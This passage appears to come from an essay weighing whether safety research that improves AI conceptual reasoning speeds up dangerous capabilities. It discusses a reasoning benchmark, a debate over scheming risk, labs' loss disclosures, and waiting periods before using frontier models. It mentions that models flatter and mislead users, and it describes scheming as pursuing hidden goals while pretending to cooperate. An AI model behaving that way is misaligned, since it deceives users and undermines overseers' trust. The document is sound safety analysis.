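They measure it with three tests. In the main one, a model rates 1,461 arguments against short texts on philosophy, AI risk and similar subjects, and scores well if its ratings match an expert's. The second checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For instance, if it gives A a probability of 30%, it should not give "A and B" 40%. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself.

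The main test counts for 60% of the index and the others for 20% each. Experts disagree with one another, so even an ideal model would probably score only about 85 on the main test. The highest realistic total is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

A critic of such projects argued that the same weaknesses hold back safety research and capabilities research. Both need good judgement about messy questions, so a model that improved at one would probably improve at the other. Methods also spread. Asking a model to think step by step led to reasoning models, though it had looked like a harmless way of getting better answers. Faster progress would leave less time for work that better AI can't speed up much, such as persuading a legislature to pass a bill.

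The critic also doubted that a lack of skill is what keeps people from handing safety research over to AI. Models still flatter their users and sometimes mislead them, so people might not trust a model with this work even if it were a brilliant researcher. In that case, making models more trustworthy would help at least as much as making them more skilled, with less risk.

A researcher who helped build a decision theory dataset argued that companies already train directly for AI research, so a little overlap with that training would hardly matter to them. Capability researchers had often told this researcher that philosophy data was too far from customers' tasks to be much use. The researcher also thought current models were trustworthy enough that making them more skilled would make them more helpful with safety research.

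The two also disagreed about whether the defenders' position was consistent. The critic found it odd to believe at the same time that outsiders can easily improve these skills, that the skills overlap with general capabilities, and that companies have already made all the easy improvements to general capabilities. The defender answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few speakers. One of its last speakers could make models much better at Ainu by supplying data, even though debating ethics in Ainu takes mostly the same skills as debating it in English. Companies have neglected Ainu, so easy improvements remain there even if none remain in English.

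The Ainu example is a good reply when a project supplies data, because recordings of philosophers' discussions would probably do little to improve a model's ability to design chips or training runs. It is a weaker reply when the project develops a new training method, since a company could apply the method to other subjects. The defender agreed that methods usually generalise. A dataset is therefore safer than a technique by the first of the five questions.

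The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google that do best on many other benchmarks were not their companies' best on the index, so conceptual reasoning is at least partly separate from general ability. But the scores of companies' most capable models have risen steadily since late 2024, which suggests that general progress improves it too. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the maximum score on the main test about a year after August 2026. If models will reach that level anyway, a special effort can bring the skill forward by about a year at most. Researchers who discount the harm of their work because others would soon do it have to discount the benefit too.

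williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, makes a different objection. On this account, current models are already somewhat misaligned, and poor conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, that is, pursuing goals of their own while pretending to cooperate. Better reasoning would remove that protection. The people williawa is answering had considered this and called it "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expected safety research to benefit more.

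If williawa is right, S is negative, and the project would be a mistake even if it didn't bring dangerous capabilities forward at all. Researchers could test part of the claim by training one of two identical models on the new data, then comparing both on AI research tasks and on tests for scheming. A small model might be too weak to scheme with or without the data, so a reassuring result would not settle the question for larger models.

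### What AI companies hold back

In December 2026 Anthropic published its record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any later training, and companies usually keep it private. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

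Joliot distrusted Szilard's plan partly because he doubted that every laboratory would keep to it. Companies that agree to limits face the same difficulty, and can deal with it only if they share some measurements. A loss curve seems fairly suitable for sharing because it shows a company's progress without revealing its methods. Rivals can still learn from it that they are behind and should try harder. Published evidence can also attract wider attention, as the Paris estimate did in 1939. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their forecasts in response to a report from METR, which evaluates AI models.

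Amodei's other promise is that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving future models. He describes this as an experiment and proposes that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period, kept up throughout | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Lifland) | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
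| 14 days (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He compares the offer to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

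The criticism is fair if the aim is to make AI safe in the time gained. But 37 days is more than three times the 11 days by which all safety research might speed up AI over three years. The comparison is rough because the two figures rest on different assumptions, but it suggests that a company's policy on using its own models can matter more for timing than whether its safety team avoids projects with side effects.

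### Where the comparison with fission fails

Many AI safety researchers work for the companies whose systems worry them, whereas Joliot did not work for the people who built the bomb. This affects who receives a result. Breit could keep a result from readers elsewhere by stopping the paper on its way to a journal. In an AI company, the capability researchers may hear about a safety result before anyone has written it up. Not publishing it then keeps it from rivals, but one of the organisations best able to use it already has it.

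One good reason to accept this is that a safety method protects people only if the developers of powerful systems use it. Whether that is reason enough depends on what one thinks of the employer. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) discusses "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", a proposal that employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and tell governments and the press. The writer Scott Alexander opposes this and wants to keep another plan available, in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to make AI safe. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this amounts to racing for dominance. For a safety researcher who accepts Alexander's plan, adding to the employer's capabilities is part of the plan, because it depends on that company being ahead.

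We can also learn very little about S from fission. Counting the neutrons from uranium did not protect anyone from a bomb. The benefits of fission research, such as nuclear power, were separate from the danger, so a physicist who delayed publication gave up credit and perhaps some progress on reactors. A safety researcher who abandons a project may leave a dangerous system without a safeguard. People who treat all dual-use research alike can miss this harm because the fission record contains almost no examples of it.

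The bomb killed people because officials decided to use it, but an AI system could cause a disaster that nobody intended, not even the company that built it. Rutherford's defence, that the community chooses how to use science, is weaker if nobody chooses the harm, although executives still choose to train and release the system.

Secrecy also works differently when the danger is an accident rather than deliberate misuse. In 1940, American physicists had no reason to want Germany to have purer graphite. But an AI company has reason to want careless rivals to have its safety methods, because an accident at a rival could harm everyone. Withholding a method that makes models both safer and more useful may slow a rival down, but it could also leave the rival's models more dangerous at each level of capability. The 1940s reasoning for secrecy still applies to deliberate misuse, such as using a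 model to help build a biological weapon. In that case, a developer can share the safeguard and withhold the details of the dangerous capability, if the two can be separated.
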